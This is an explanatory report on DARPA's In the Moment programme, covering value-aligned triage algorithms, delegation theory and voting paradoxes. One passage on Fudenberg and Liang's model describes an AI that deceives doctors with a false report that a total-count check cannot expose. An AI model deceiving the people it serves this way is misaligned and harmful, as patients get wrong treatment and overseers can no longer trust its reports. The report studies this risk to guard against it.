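# Trusted algorithms for decisions on which experts disagree: what defence research has found

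## Decisions on which experts disagree, and the DARPA programme that studies them

Competent people disagree about the right answer to some urgent decisions. Military medics face such decisions in triage, when they sort casualties by who gets treatment or evacuation first because there is not enough for everyone at once. In 2022 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited bids for research on whether people will hand such decisions to an algorithmic decision-maker. This is a program that picks an action in a scenario, either to advise a person or to decide in their place. The central idea of DARPA's programme, In the Moment (ITM), is to set the algorithm to decide as a particular trusted person would, and then test whether people are more willing to rely on it. British defence scientists ran trials with ITM's methods in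 2025.

### Two casualties and one set of supplies

Suppose that a vehicle has hit a mine and two of the people in it are bleeding heavily. The medic on the spot has blood and surgical supplies for one of them, and the helicopter is an hour away. One casualty is a sergeant from the medic's own unit. The other is a driver from a different unit. The odds, which are imaginary, look like this:

| | Sergeant (own unit) | Driver (another unit) |
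|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival with the supplies | 50% | 80% |
| Chance of survival without them | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of full recovery for a survivor | 90% | 20% |

Two experienced medics, Harris and Novak, consider the same figures and reach different decisions, though neither makes a mistake in medicine or arithmetic. Harris wants to save as many lives as possible and treats the driver, because the expected number of survivors is 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 if the driver gets the supplies and 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 if the sergeant gets them. Novak cares more about the lives that the survivors will go on to lead and treats the sergeant, because that gives (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.51 expected full recoveries, while treating the driver gives (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.25.

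People can disagree about a case like this for different reasons. They might differ on the facts, as they would if Harris thought the driver had a second, hidden bleed and Novak did not. A scan would settle that. Or they might agree on the injuries but differ on the predictions. If Harris came to believe that the driver's chance with the supplies was below 70%, treating the sergeant would save more lives in expectation, and Harris would switch without any change of values. Records of similar casualties could settle that prediction, at least roughly. But in the case as described, the two medics agree on every number. They disagree about how much a survivor's later health should count against survival itself, which no scan or record can settle.

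(A third medic might treat the sergeant simply because he belongs to the unit. That is Novak's choice on other grounds, so a single choice tells an observer rather little about the person who made it.)

The usual way to grade a program is to count how many of its answers match an answer key, but here somebody would have to write the key. If the key's answer is "driver", Novak scores zero, and so does any program that decides as Novak does, even though Novak has only disagreed with whoever wrote the key. A vote among medics only measures how common each view is. Waiting for the outcome does not help much either. If the driver gets the supplies and dies, Harris had already allowed for that one-in-five chance. If he lives with a severe disability, Harris and Novak will still disagree about whether he was the right person to treat.

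Someone can still check the 80% against records, and a medic who gave the supplies to a third man with a broken finger would be wrong by both Harris's and Novak's standards. Evaluators can use accuracy to grade the inputs to the choice and rule out bad options, but not to grade the choice between the two options that remain.

### DARPA's definition

DARPA started from this problem when it announced ITM on 3 March 2022. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, then the programme manager, pointed out that conventional ways of evaluating AI require people to agree first on the right outcomes. The formal call for bids, DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), followed on 14 March. It defines difficult decisions as those on which trusted decision-makers frequently disagree, which have no right answer, and which are hard because of uncertainty,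 time pressure, limited resources and conflicting values. DARPA lists several sources of difficulty, including too many or too few options, too much or too little information, and not knowing how to value an outcome even when one can foresee it.

The definition combines an observable claim, that experts disagree, with a philosophical one, that no right answer exists. Disagreement does not establish the second claim, since doctors disagree about diagnoses that a post-mortem later settles. It is safer to call a decision difficult when trusted experts disagree on it and have no agreed right answer, and the rest of this report uses the term that way. The original definition also covers both uncertainty and conflicting values, so it includes disputes that better data would resolve (Harris at 70%) and disputes that better data would not affect.

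Turek took his proposed substitute for an answer key from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where the edge of an organ or tumour lies, so researchers compare a program's line with the range of lines experts have drawn. If it falls within that range, they count the program as comparable to a human. ITM would apply the same method to decisions by giving scenarios to trusted people, working out the distribution of their tendencies, then giving the same scenarios to an algorithm and comparing its tendencies with that distribution.

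The analogy makes the method look slightly better than it is. A tumour usually has an edge, even if nobody can trace it exactly, so the experts' lines fall around that edge. Harris's and Novak's decisions may have no such common point, and an algorithm halfway between them would decide like neither. DARPA anticipated part of this difficulty, since it asked bidders how their scores would handle a distribution with several peaks. However, its target for the first phase was to match the largest cluster of experts. If most trusted medics are like Harris, that target reintroduces the majority vote in another form. The second phase's target, matching a single individual, avoids this but requires choosing the individual.

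### The hypothesis and the meaning of trust

The algorithm has to match a person's decision-making attributes, which are measurable tendencies that shape difficult decisions, such as how far someone favours their own unit. Programme papers call them key decision-making attributes, or KDMAs. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes an attribute as something that shapes an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise". In 2022, by contrast, DARPA had counted subject-matter expertise among the characteristics of interest. The later definition is cleaner because it separates attributes from competence. Harris and Novak are equally competent, so the attribute accounts for the remaining difference between them.

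The hypothesis is that people delegate more readily to a decision-maker whose attributes match their own. The British government put it in almost those words in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026), and applied it to "someone or something", so it covers human delegates as well as machines. If it is right, Harris will be more willing to hand the two casualties to an algorithm that would treat the driver than to one that would treat the sergeant, though Harris might still prefer to keep the decision. The hypothesis could be true whether or not Harris's priorities are good.

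The hypothesis also fits only one of the two motivating examples that DARPA gave in 2022. In the first, an algorithm at a combat support hospital would be tuned to decide as the hospital's commander, a senior trauma surgeon, does, and the commander would probably answer for its decisions. The hypothesis fits this case exactly, because the person who delegates is also the person the algorithm imitates. In the second, a small unit in the field whose members have little medical training would use an algorithm that imitates a group of highly experienced triage experts. A novice who hands a decision to that algorithm is relying on its match with somebody else. Evidence that people trust a machine that resembles themselves would not settle whether they trust one that resembles an expert whom they have reason to respect.

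DARPA borrowed its notion of trust from a 1995 paper by the organisational researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman. They define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting it to do something that matters to oneself, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". DARPA narrows this to the willingness to delegate, meaning to give someone or something else the authority to decide. In the model behind the programme, a person judges how trustworthy the other party seems, weighs that against the risk, and takes the risk if trust is stronger. ITM adds an alignment score, nominally between 0 and 1, that measures how closely the algorithm's attributes match the person's. This score is supposed to stand in for the perceived risk. The outcome then affects later trust, though only weakly for difficult decisions, for the same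 reason that Harris learns so little from the driver's death.

*DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) notes that AI researchers often base trust on technical performance, such as error rates, whereas ITM looks to human characteristics such as risk tolerance and rule-following. Some substitute for the error rate is necessary when there is no answer key. But willingness to delegate is a fact about the person who delegates, and people are sometimes willing to rely on things that do not deserve it. A medic who favours his own unit, for example, may trust an algorithm more because it shares what others would call a bias. DARPA recognises this distinction in *When Should Machines Decide?* (2024), which describes the aim as AI that people would be "willing to trust" and would "not be foolish to do so", but the programme's headline target measures only willingness.

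### Contractors, phases and targets

DARPA divided the work into four technical areas and announced the winning bidders in June 2023 in *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts*.

| Technical area | Task | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Characterising decision-makers | Identify and measure attributes; produce the alignment score | Raytheon BBN Technologies; Soar Technology |
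| 2. Human-aligned algorithms | Build algorithms that can take on a group's or a person's attributes | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
| 3. Evaluation | Design and run the tests, including those of delegation | CACI International |
| 4. Policy and practice | Advise on law, ethics and military policy; draft a model for certifying such algorithms | University of Maryland Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security; Institute for Defense Analyses |

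To prevent a conflict of interest, DARPA barred the evaluator from holding a contract in either of the first two areas. The separation is less complete in publication. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the evaluation team, lists staff of BBN and Kitware among the primary researchers.

DARPA planned a 24-month Phase 1 on triage in small, isolated units and an 18-month Phase 2 on mass-casualty events, with a possible third phase to adapt the technology for a government user. In the main test, triage professionals would see sets of decisions without knowing whether they came from an aligned algorithm, a human professional or a baseline algorithm (the same kind of program, but not adjusted to a person's attributes). They would then say which decision-maker they would delegate to. DARPA's preliminary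 goal was for them to prefer the aligned algorithm to the baseline 60% of the time in Phase 1 and 85% in Phase 2 (80% in one passage of the same document).

These percentages describe choices between two algorithms, and a medic who would rather delegate the decision to neither can still prefer one of them. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) misstates the goal as raising "the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI" from 60% to 85%, which would be a far stronger result. McVay and colleagues report that military medical staff chose the aligned algorithm in 85% of forced choices. This meets the target, but it does not show that the staff would delegate any of their decisions, let alone 85%.

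Kitware built its algorithms around large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text. This was not quite what Turek had expected. In 2023 he thought that triage would probably call for methods that do not rely primarily on training data, since those that do can be brittle. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple arithmetic rule then picks the option closest to the target person.

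According to Kitware, Phase 2 began in April 2025 and added a second domain, the defence of computer networks, where the aims of keeping data confidential, keeping it intact and keeping systems available can conflict. A defender who shuts down a server to stop a leak sacrifices availability to protect confidentiality, and experts can disagree about when that is worthwhile. Adding this domain is a sensible test of whether the approach applies to difficult decisions in general or only to those medics make. However, the evaluation team's slides still list cyber defence as a possible future direction, and their delegation results cover only triage.

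In October 2025 Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory ran trials with DARPA's methods and equipment at Colchester and Brize Norton. The scientists measured medics' attributes, including how much weight they gave to a patient's future quality of life, military affiliation and role as attacker or victim. They then showed the medics decisions from a simulated lead medic whose attributes either matched or clashed with theirs, and revealed only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

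As of December 2026, DARPA describes the programme as an investigation of whether aligning "super intelligence" to individual humans affects their willingness to delegate in high-stakes domains. The phrase means AI. An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to use it in place of "AI" while leaving legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. DARPA has four goals: to characterise how people decide, to build virtual-reality settings that reproduce some of the pressure, to make algorithms that can align with groups or individuals and test whether people delegate to them, and to develop a theory that predicts delegation across domains. In 2022, DARPA wrote of building, evaluating and fielding algorithms, but the emphasis has since shifted to whether alignment affects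 people's willingness to delegate.

### Advising, deciding under review and deciding alone

DARPA opened its 2022 call for bids by asking for research towards algorithms that can take on "human-off-the-loop" responsibilities, meaning that the machine decides and no person reviews the decision before it takes effect. It put out of scope any approach that needs a human in the loop or on the loop to make the difficult decisions, whether during the programme's evaluations or in operational use. It labelled both motivating examples "fully-autonomous". Critics objected to this aim in 2022, but DARPA was still pursuing it in August 2025, when it invited small businesses to study attributes. In its *SBIR* notice, DARPA linked that work to expanding "human off the loop" algorithms and to systems that work "with, for, or in place of human decision-makers".

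Much of the publicity, however, presents the algorithms as aids to human judgment. The trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics described the 2022 call as a request for algorithms that "can help humans with decision-making". Kitware wrote in January 2026 that its AI "supports human judgment rather than overriding it", but it also describes the focus of Phase 2 as human-off-the-loop delegation. Drexel University's *Drexel Joins DARPA Effort to Develop AI Algorithm* calls the system Trustworthy Algorithmic Delegate and quotes a team member as saying that no numerical algorithm "can take the place of human judgment".

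Some of this is probably just how organisations write about AI and the military, but some of the ambiguity is real. Turek said in 2023 that he expected the work to support both fully automated decisions and semi-automated ones that a human could override. DARPA also classed ITM as basic research, excluded bids to build the two motivating examples directly, and said it was taking the human out of the loop to find the limits of the framework. A program that scores options for Harris to look at could, with few changes, act on those scores itself.

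The difference is who has authority when the choice is made. If the algorithm advises, it displays "treat the driver", perhaps with reasons, and nothing happens until Harris acts. Researchers then need to find out whether medics with the advice decide better, by their own standards, than medics without it. If the algorithm decides under review, the driver gets the supplies unless Harris intervenes. This review works only if Harris has the time, information and confidence to object, and a mass-casualty event takes these away. A medic with thirty casualties and a few seconds for each may not be able to properly review the algorithm's decisions.

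If the algorithm decides alone, Harris's only decision is to hand over to it, and Harris must make that decision before knowing who the casualties will be. A match between the two sets of attributes matters much more here than it does for advice, because Harris can ignore advice from a program whose attributes resemble Novak's but cannot recall the supplies once they have gone to the sergeant.

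## Theory: when it makes sense to hand over a decision about values

Before Harris can hand the decision about the two casualties to an algorithm, someone has to decide how the algorithm will handle a question on which Harris and Novak disagree. It could follow the majority of experts, copy one trusted person, apply a fixed protocol, or present the defensible options and leave the choice to a person.

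These approaches can give different results in the same case. Suppose six of ten trusted medics think like Harris, the hospital commander thinks like Novak, and the local protocol gives the supplies to whoever is more likely to die without them. An algorithm that follows the majority treats the driver. One that copies the commander treats the sergeant. One that applies the protocol also treats the sergeant, because without the supplies he has a 90% chance of dying and the driver has a 70% chance. An algorithm that presents the range lists both options with the reasons for each, leaves out the man with the broken finger, and waits for a decision.

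### Following the majority

A good argument for using majority rule to choose between two options does not depend on there being a right answer. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proposed that a voting procedure should work for any combination of votes, count every voter equally, favour neither option in advance and respond when voters change their minds. Under the last condition, an extra vote for the driver breaks a tie in his favour and never counts against him. May proved that only majority rule meets all four conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Anyone who wants to give the commander's vote extra weight, or to start with a presumption in favour of the medic's own unit, has to give up one of the conditions and explain why.

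The better-known argument, the jury theorem that the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet published in 1785, does require a right answer. If each voter is more likely than not to judge a fact correctly, and voters err independently, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. Three medics who are each right 70% of the time about whether the driver has a hidden bleed will form a correct majority 78% of the time, and eleven will do so 92% of the time. The theorem therefore supports pooling medics' opinions about bleeding (unless they all trained together and make the same mistakes), but not about whether recovery matters more than survival, since that question may have no right answer.

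Majority rule also leaves the fewest voters on the losing side, which maximises voters' total satisfaction if they all have the same amount at stake. In triage, though, the casualties have the most at stake and do not get a vote.

With three options, the majority may not have a coherent view. For example, three experts might rank three patients who all need the only operating table. Expert 1 ranks them by chance of survival, expert 2 by chance of full recovery and expert 3 by urgency.

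| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | A | B | C |
| Expert 2 | B | C | A |
| Expert 3 | C | A | B |

Experts 1 and 3 prefer patient A to B, experts 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and experts 2 and 3 prefer C to A. The majority's preferences run in a circle, so whichever patient goes first, two of the three experts prefer the same other patient.

A program that compares patients two at a time and keeps the winner will still give an answer, but the answer depends on which two it compares first. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C, so it chooses C. If it starts with B and C, it chooses A, and if it starts with A and C, it chooses B. The order in which patients arrived could decide who gets the operating table, and nobody could tell this from the output.

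Condorcet discovered this circle too. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the conditions that he wanted a procedure for combining rankings to meet:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
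- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others think. Arrow called such a person a dictator.
- The combined ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

When there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, strengthened this result by showing that if a procedure allows circles but meets the other conditions, some set of rankings will produce a circle that runs through every option, for example through all thirty casualties in a group of thirty.

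A group can still make decisions, but the designer has to drop one of the conditions. If the experts disagree only along a single scale, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting among an odd number of experts never goes in a circle and selects the median expert's favourite. This might describe medics who disagree about how much blood to hold in reserve, but probably not medics who rank individual patients by survival, recovery and urgency. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking, drops the last condition, but it produces a tie in the example above, with six points for each of the three patients.

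Grades are more promising than rankings because they carry more information. Suppose the experts grade each patient's claim out of ten. Expert 1 gives A, B and C grades of 9, 7 and 2, expert 2 gives them 3, 9 and 4, and expert 3 gives them 8, 6 and 9. These grades fit the rankings in the table, but the median grades are 8, 7 and 4, so A goes first. This works only if an 8 from one expert means the same as an 8 from another. If the experts use the scale differently, a problem similar to Arrow's returns.

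Developers of language models run into the same difficulty, often without consciously choosing a voting rule. They commonly train a scoring program on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions the scores rank answers exactly as a version of the Borda count would. Such a ranking favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out that no scoring program can represent the majority's preferences if most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a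 higher score than A.

A baseline algorithm built on a language model already has some priorities. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) used 1,248 variants of emergency triage cases to infer how heavily GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models weigh missing a serious case against raising a false alarm. The weights varied substantially between models, and clinicians could not easily anticipate them.

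### Copying one trusted person

An algorithm that copies one person meets all of Arrow's conditions except the one that rules out a dictator. That would disqualify it for an election, but the commander of a combat hospital already has the authority to set priorities and is accountable for them, and it is not obvious that a vote among medics would be more legitimate. Copying one person also preserves a distinctive view that averaging would obscure, and users know whose judgment they are getting.

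A single person can still be incoherent, because Arrow's theorem applies to three criteria used by one commander just as it does to three experts. A commander who ranks patients by survival, recovery and urgency, and picks whichever patient wins on two of the three, can end up with the same circular ranking. Harris and Novak avoid this because they compare amounts (0.9 expected survivors against 0.8), not just ranks. A good copy therefore has to capture how much weight the person gives each consideration, as well as which considerations matter to them.

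Choices are poor evidence of those weights. The philosopher Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, notes that someone who picks an option might have preferred it all along, come to prefer it by thinking it over, or picked arbitrarily. If Novak was torn and chose the sergeant only because the helicopter crew was waiting, a program that learns from that choice acquires a preference Novak never had. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that a program trained purely to match what people do will copy their oversights when it should be serving their interests. If it learns from Novak's choices at the end of a twenty-hour shift, it may mostly learn the effects of tiredness. The paper proposes instead setting the standard in advance, using principles that have broad support.

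### Following a fixed protocol

People can debate a protocol before there are casualties to treat. A protocol also treats like cases alike, and anyone who has it and the facts can check whether the algorithm followed it, which is much harder to do with an algorithm that imitates the commander.

Wang's example is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. One possible rule ranks all candidates nationally by medical urgency, minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Once someone has chosen the size of the penalty, the rule can rank candidates as soon as a liver arrives, without a doctor's judgement. A large penalty favours patients who live nearby, while a small one favours the sickest patients anywhere in the country but means that organs travel further. Researchers simulated hundreds of such rules and discarded those that did worse on one measure without doing better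 on another. They left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers.

A protocol therefore moves the disagreement to an earlier meeting, among different people. "Maximise expected survivors" is Harris's opinion made official, and Novak will object to it just as much. The move may still be worthwhile, because a committee has time to consult and has to defend its decision. But the committee cannot foresee everything, and the algorithm will apply the rule even to cases the committee never imagined. Experts also differ on how closely to follow protocols. *ALIGN* (2025), which describes a system for steering language models through their instructions, uses a set of triage scenarios in which "protocol focus" is a decision-making attribute, alongside fairness and risk aversion.

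### Presenting the range of defensible options

If Harris and Novak are both reasonable, an algorithm that displays only "treat the driver" hides something the medic would want to know. Presenting the range avoids this. It also eliminates bad options without transferring authority.

To do this, a program has to distinguish a hard choice from an easy one. Wang suggests giving it a panel of scoring rules with slightly different weights. When every rule picks the same option, the program has an answer, and when they split, it reports that the choice is hard. The two casualties show how this could work. Let each option's value be the expected number of survivors plus *w* times the expected number of full recoveries:

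- Treat the driver: 0.9 + 0.25*w*
- Treat the sergeant: 0.8 + 0.51*w*

The two are equal when *w* is about 0.38. Harris, who counts only survivors, has a *w* of zero, while Novak's is very large. A panel with weights from 0.1 to 0.3 would unanimously treat the driver, but one with weights from 0.2 to 0.6 would split.

Suppose the driver's chance with the supplies then rises from 80% to 81%. The break-even weight moves to about 0.43, and the wider panel still splits. Philosophers use small improvements like this to tell a hard choice from a tie, because even a slight improvement to one side would break a tie.

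This approach is weakest when there is little time to decide. Wang accepts that a self-driving car that returned every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous, and says the same is probably true of military uses. In a human-off-the-loop arrangement, there is nobody to return the choice to. Somebody must also decide how wide the range should be. A designer who sets it at 0.1 to 0.3 rules out Novak's view without arguing against it. If the range is too wide, medics will get a list that presents eccentric views as though they had serious support.

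AI researchers have their own terms for some of these approaches. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways in which a model can reflect diverse values. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window (the range of politically acceptable opinion), means that the model presents all the reasonable answers. Steerable pluralism means that users can direct the model to answer from a specified perspective. Distributional pluralism means that the model gives each answer as often as a particular population does.

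Copying one person is a form of steering, and so is following a protocol if the specified perspective is a set of rules. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes matching a particular culture as a popular use of steering, whereas the second phase of DARPA's programme aims to match a single individual. Presenting the range of views is Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this, so producing the range is no longer the main obstacle.

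Majority rule differs from all three forms, although people might confuse it with the distributional one. If 60% of medics would treat the driver and 40% the sergeant, an algorithm that follows the majority always treats the driver, while a distributional algorithm treats the driver in 60% of identical cases and the sergeant in the rest. The distributional approach is useful for simulating a population of medics, and it gives the minority view some influence. But it leaves each casualty's treatment to chance, and it agrees with a randomly chosen medic only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% for the majority's choice. Sorensen and colleagues say that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

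### When delegating pays

Whichever approach the algorithm follows, Harris has to decide whether to hand the decision over to it. The simplest analysis compares the possible error from Harris getting the facts wrong with the possible error from the algorithm applying priorities that differ from Harris's.

Suppose Harris has to decide how many units of blood to hold back for casualties who have not arrived yet. The best number depends on a fact, how many more are coming, and on a value, how much to favour the people already in the tent. Let *x* be the best number by Harris's own values, given the true facts. Let the loss from any other number be the square of its distance from *x*, so that large misses count far more than small ones. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) uses a loss of this kind to model delegation to AI.

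If Harris decides alone, he applies the right values to an imperfect estimate. He chooses *x* + *e*, where *e* is an error with mean zero and variance *s*². His expected loss is the average of *e*², which is *s*².

If he delegates to an agent who knows the facts but whose values differ from his, the agent chooses *x* + *d*, where *d* is the size of that difference in units of blood. The loss is *d*². So delegating pays when

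*d*² < *s*²

If Harris's estimates are typically off by 3 units, his expected loss is 9. An algorithm that gets the facts right but always holds back 2 units more than he would like gives him a loss of 4, so he should delegate. If it holds back 4 units more, the loss is 16 and he should decide himself.

Real algorithms also get facts wrong. If these errors average zero and have variance *t*², the expected loss from delegating becomes *d*² + *t*².

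| Harris's typical error (*s*) | Difference in values (*d*) | Algorithm's typical error (*t*) | Loss if Harris decides | Loss if he delegates | Delegate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 16 | No |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 16 | No |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | No |

In the fourth row, Harris should keep the decision even though the algorithm's values match his perfectly, because the algorithm is worse than he is at predicting casualties. The last row has the same algorithm as the first, but Harris is a better forecaster in that row, so he has less to gain from using the algorithm.

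Any alignment score that averages over scenarios can also hide a difference in values. An algorithm that holds back 4 units too many in half of cases and 4 too few in the other half matches Harris on average, but its loss is 16 in every case.

Harris's own error depends partly on how much time he spends. If he knows from experience that the right reserve varies with a variance of 16, and a radio report gives him an estimate with an error variance of 9, the best combination of the two has a variance of 9 × 16 / (9 + 16) = 5.76. He should then delegate only if *d* is below 2.4. But listening takes time. If the delay adds 3 points of loss, his total rises to 8.76 and the limit goes back up to almost 3, so time pressure makes it reasonable to accept a worse match.

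All this assumes that Harris knows *d*, but He and colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how closely an AI's choices match their own. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider someone who cannot tell whether an AI shares their aims or is working against them. In their example, 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who does not is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The AI sees a characteristic that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the result is worth 0.4. In the worst case, the AI falsely reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and none of the smaller group do. The doctors then treat the larger group, none of whom need it, and the result is worth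 −0.6.

The false report implies that 40% of patients need treatment overall, which matches the known total, so checking that figure would not reveal that the report is false. If these were the only two possible outcomes, using the AI would be better than treating nobody only if the chance of the good outcome were above 60%. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. When only a quarter of patients need treatment, an AI whose information only separates 1% of patients from the rest can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%.

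### Delegating every decision or one kind of decision

An algorithm that decides alone at a combat hospital would face many types of decision besides the blood reserve, including some that nobody anticipated. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take for a person to prefer delegating no matter what the decision turned out to be.

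The theory starts with an agent who has the same values as the person. In that case, delegating every decision is rational if and only if the person totally trusts the agent's beliefs. Total trust means that, for any quantity and any amount, if Harris learns that the algorithm expects the quantity to be at least that amount, he must expect this too. Suppose Harris thinks the driver is as likely as not to have a hidden bleed, and believes that the algorithm will put the probability at 80% if there is a bleed and at 10% if there is not. He does not know which figure it will report, but he takes the higher one to indicate a bleed and the lower one to indicate none, so he should let it decide. If he thought that the algorithm reported 90% in some cases where the true chance was 70%, total trust would fail, because some treatments are worth the risk at 90% but not at 70%.

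If the agent's values may differ, the person must also agree with its preferences. Once Harris learned exactly what the algorithm believed and valued, he could strictly prefer one action to another only if the algorithm did too. The proof works because a single exception is enough. If the two rank one pair of actions differently, then in some possible decision only those two options matter, and Harris would do better to make that decision himself. For example, a medic who gives full recoveries a weight of 0.37 and an algorithm that gives them 0.40 would agree about almost every pair of casualties. But the break-even weight for the sergeant and the driver is 0.38, so the medic would treat the driver and the algorithm would treat the sergeant.

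This test is very strict. In that example, the algorithm fails even though the medic loses less than a hundredth of a survivor's value by delegating. An algorithm that fails may therefore be good enough for most purposes. But the theorem means that a good match on some decisions is not enough to show that it is safe to delegate all of them.

Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify. Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected losses over the decisions that a person is likely to face. Suppose there are a hundred cases with two casualties each. The algorithm's priorities differ from Harris's, so it chooses against his values in ten cases, losing an average of 0.1 expected survivors in each, or one life in total. If Harris decided alone, he would misread the injuries and choose the wrong casualty by his own standards in fifteen cases, losing an average of 0.2 in each, or three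 lives in total. Delegating would therefore save two lives by his own standards.

One of their examples shows how much misalignment a person can tolerate. Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Her best strategy is always to open it, which gives her 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain before he decides for her. If he shares her values, delegating to him raises her average to 2.33. But if Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability, her average falls to 1.92 and she should keep the decision. A difference of less than 1 in either direction would not change any of Bob's choices, so Alice would still get 2.33. When the choice is between a few distinct options, a moderate difference in values may do no harm, whereas in the blood example every difference makes the outcome worse.

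Whether to hand over a decision also depends on what an agent is able to do, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. An algorithm connected to every aid station might send a second set of supplies by another helicopter, an option Harris does not have. That could make it worth using even if its priorities were fairly different from his. Greater reach also gives an algorithm more ways to do harm.

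The theory assumes that both parties have definite preferences over every pair of options and act to maximise expected value, so it does not cover decisions where someone is torn. Harris and Novak have definite preferences, but a medic who is torn between the two casualties does not, which leaves no fixed point from which to measure *d*. Wang thinks that such a medic would have reason to be suspicious of an algorithm that never treats a choice as hard, as we would be of a person who felt no difficulty choosing between caring for an elderly mother and joining the fight against the Nazis.

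### Why alignment does not establish trustworthiness

A match in values is not enough to justify delegating a decision to an algorithm. The algorithm must also judge the facts well enough compared with the person who would otherwise decide. Medics may be more willing to delegate when the values match, regardless of how competent the algorithm is, so an evaluator would have to measure both the match and the algorithm's competence.

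A competent program that perfectly matches the person who delegates to it can still make the wrong decision, because every loss in the calculations above is a loss by that person's standards. In an example from *ALIGN*, a program has to choose between treating a thief and treating a less seriously injured person who tried to stop the theft. The baseline version treats the thief first because of the injuries. When its users set it to give heavy weight to what people deserve, it treats the other person first, citing "moral merit". For a medic who thinks that thieves should wait, the second version has a *d* of zero, so delegating to it makes sense. But measuring the match between the medic and the program cannot show whether thieves should wait.

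DARPA proposes to copy trusted experts, and if a commander deserves trust, a competent copy of that commander presumably does too. But this argument depends on whatever reasons people had for trusting the commander, such as a good record or a fair selection process. Aligning an algorithm with the commander can transfer that trustworthiness, but it transfers the commander's prejudices equally well.

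The distinction matters most for DARPA's example of a small unit with little medical training. A novice makes large factual errors, so delegating can make sense even when the algorithm's values are quite far from the novice's own. Matching the algorithm's values to the novice's would achieve little, and it could do harm if the novice's priorities came from inexperience. The novice needs an algorithm that assesses injuries well and copies someone whose priorities can be defended, including to the driver. He has his own claims on the decision, but none of these calculations include him.

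## Measuring how a person makes difficult decisions

An algorithm can copy a commander's priorities only if someone has measured them, and the measurement is useful only if those priorities are steady. Disagreement among trained staff does not prove that each person's priorities are steady. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, Deshayes, Andersson Hagiwara and colleagues (2026) asked 34 Swedish ambulance nurses to sort the same 30 written cases into four levels of urgency. All the nurses were trained in the triage system, an adaptation of the South African Triage Scale, and could consult their guidelines. They agreed unanimously on three cases. On nine others, their answers ranged from the most urgent level to the least, with all four levels used. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.60, and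 values below 0.67 are conventionally considered poor.

Neither years in the ambulance service nor specialist education explained the levels the nurses chose. The nurses may have had different priorities, but some may also have misjudged the cases, or may have answered differently on another day. An algorithm should copy only the differences in priorities. If Harris treats the driver on Monday and the sergeant on Tuesday in identical circumstances, an algorithm that reproduces both choices is copying random variation.

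### Separating values from noise and error

One way to measure noise in a person's decisions is to give them the same case twice. In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, senior medical students and junior doctors who saw a case again chose the same urgency level 74% of the time. Two people with identical tendencies and this much noise would also disagree with each other in about a quarter of cases, so that much disagreement between two medics is not evidence that their values differ.

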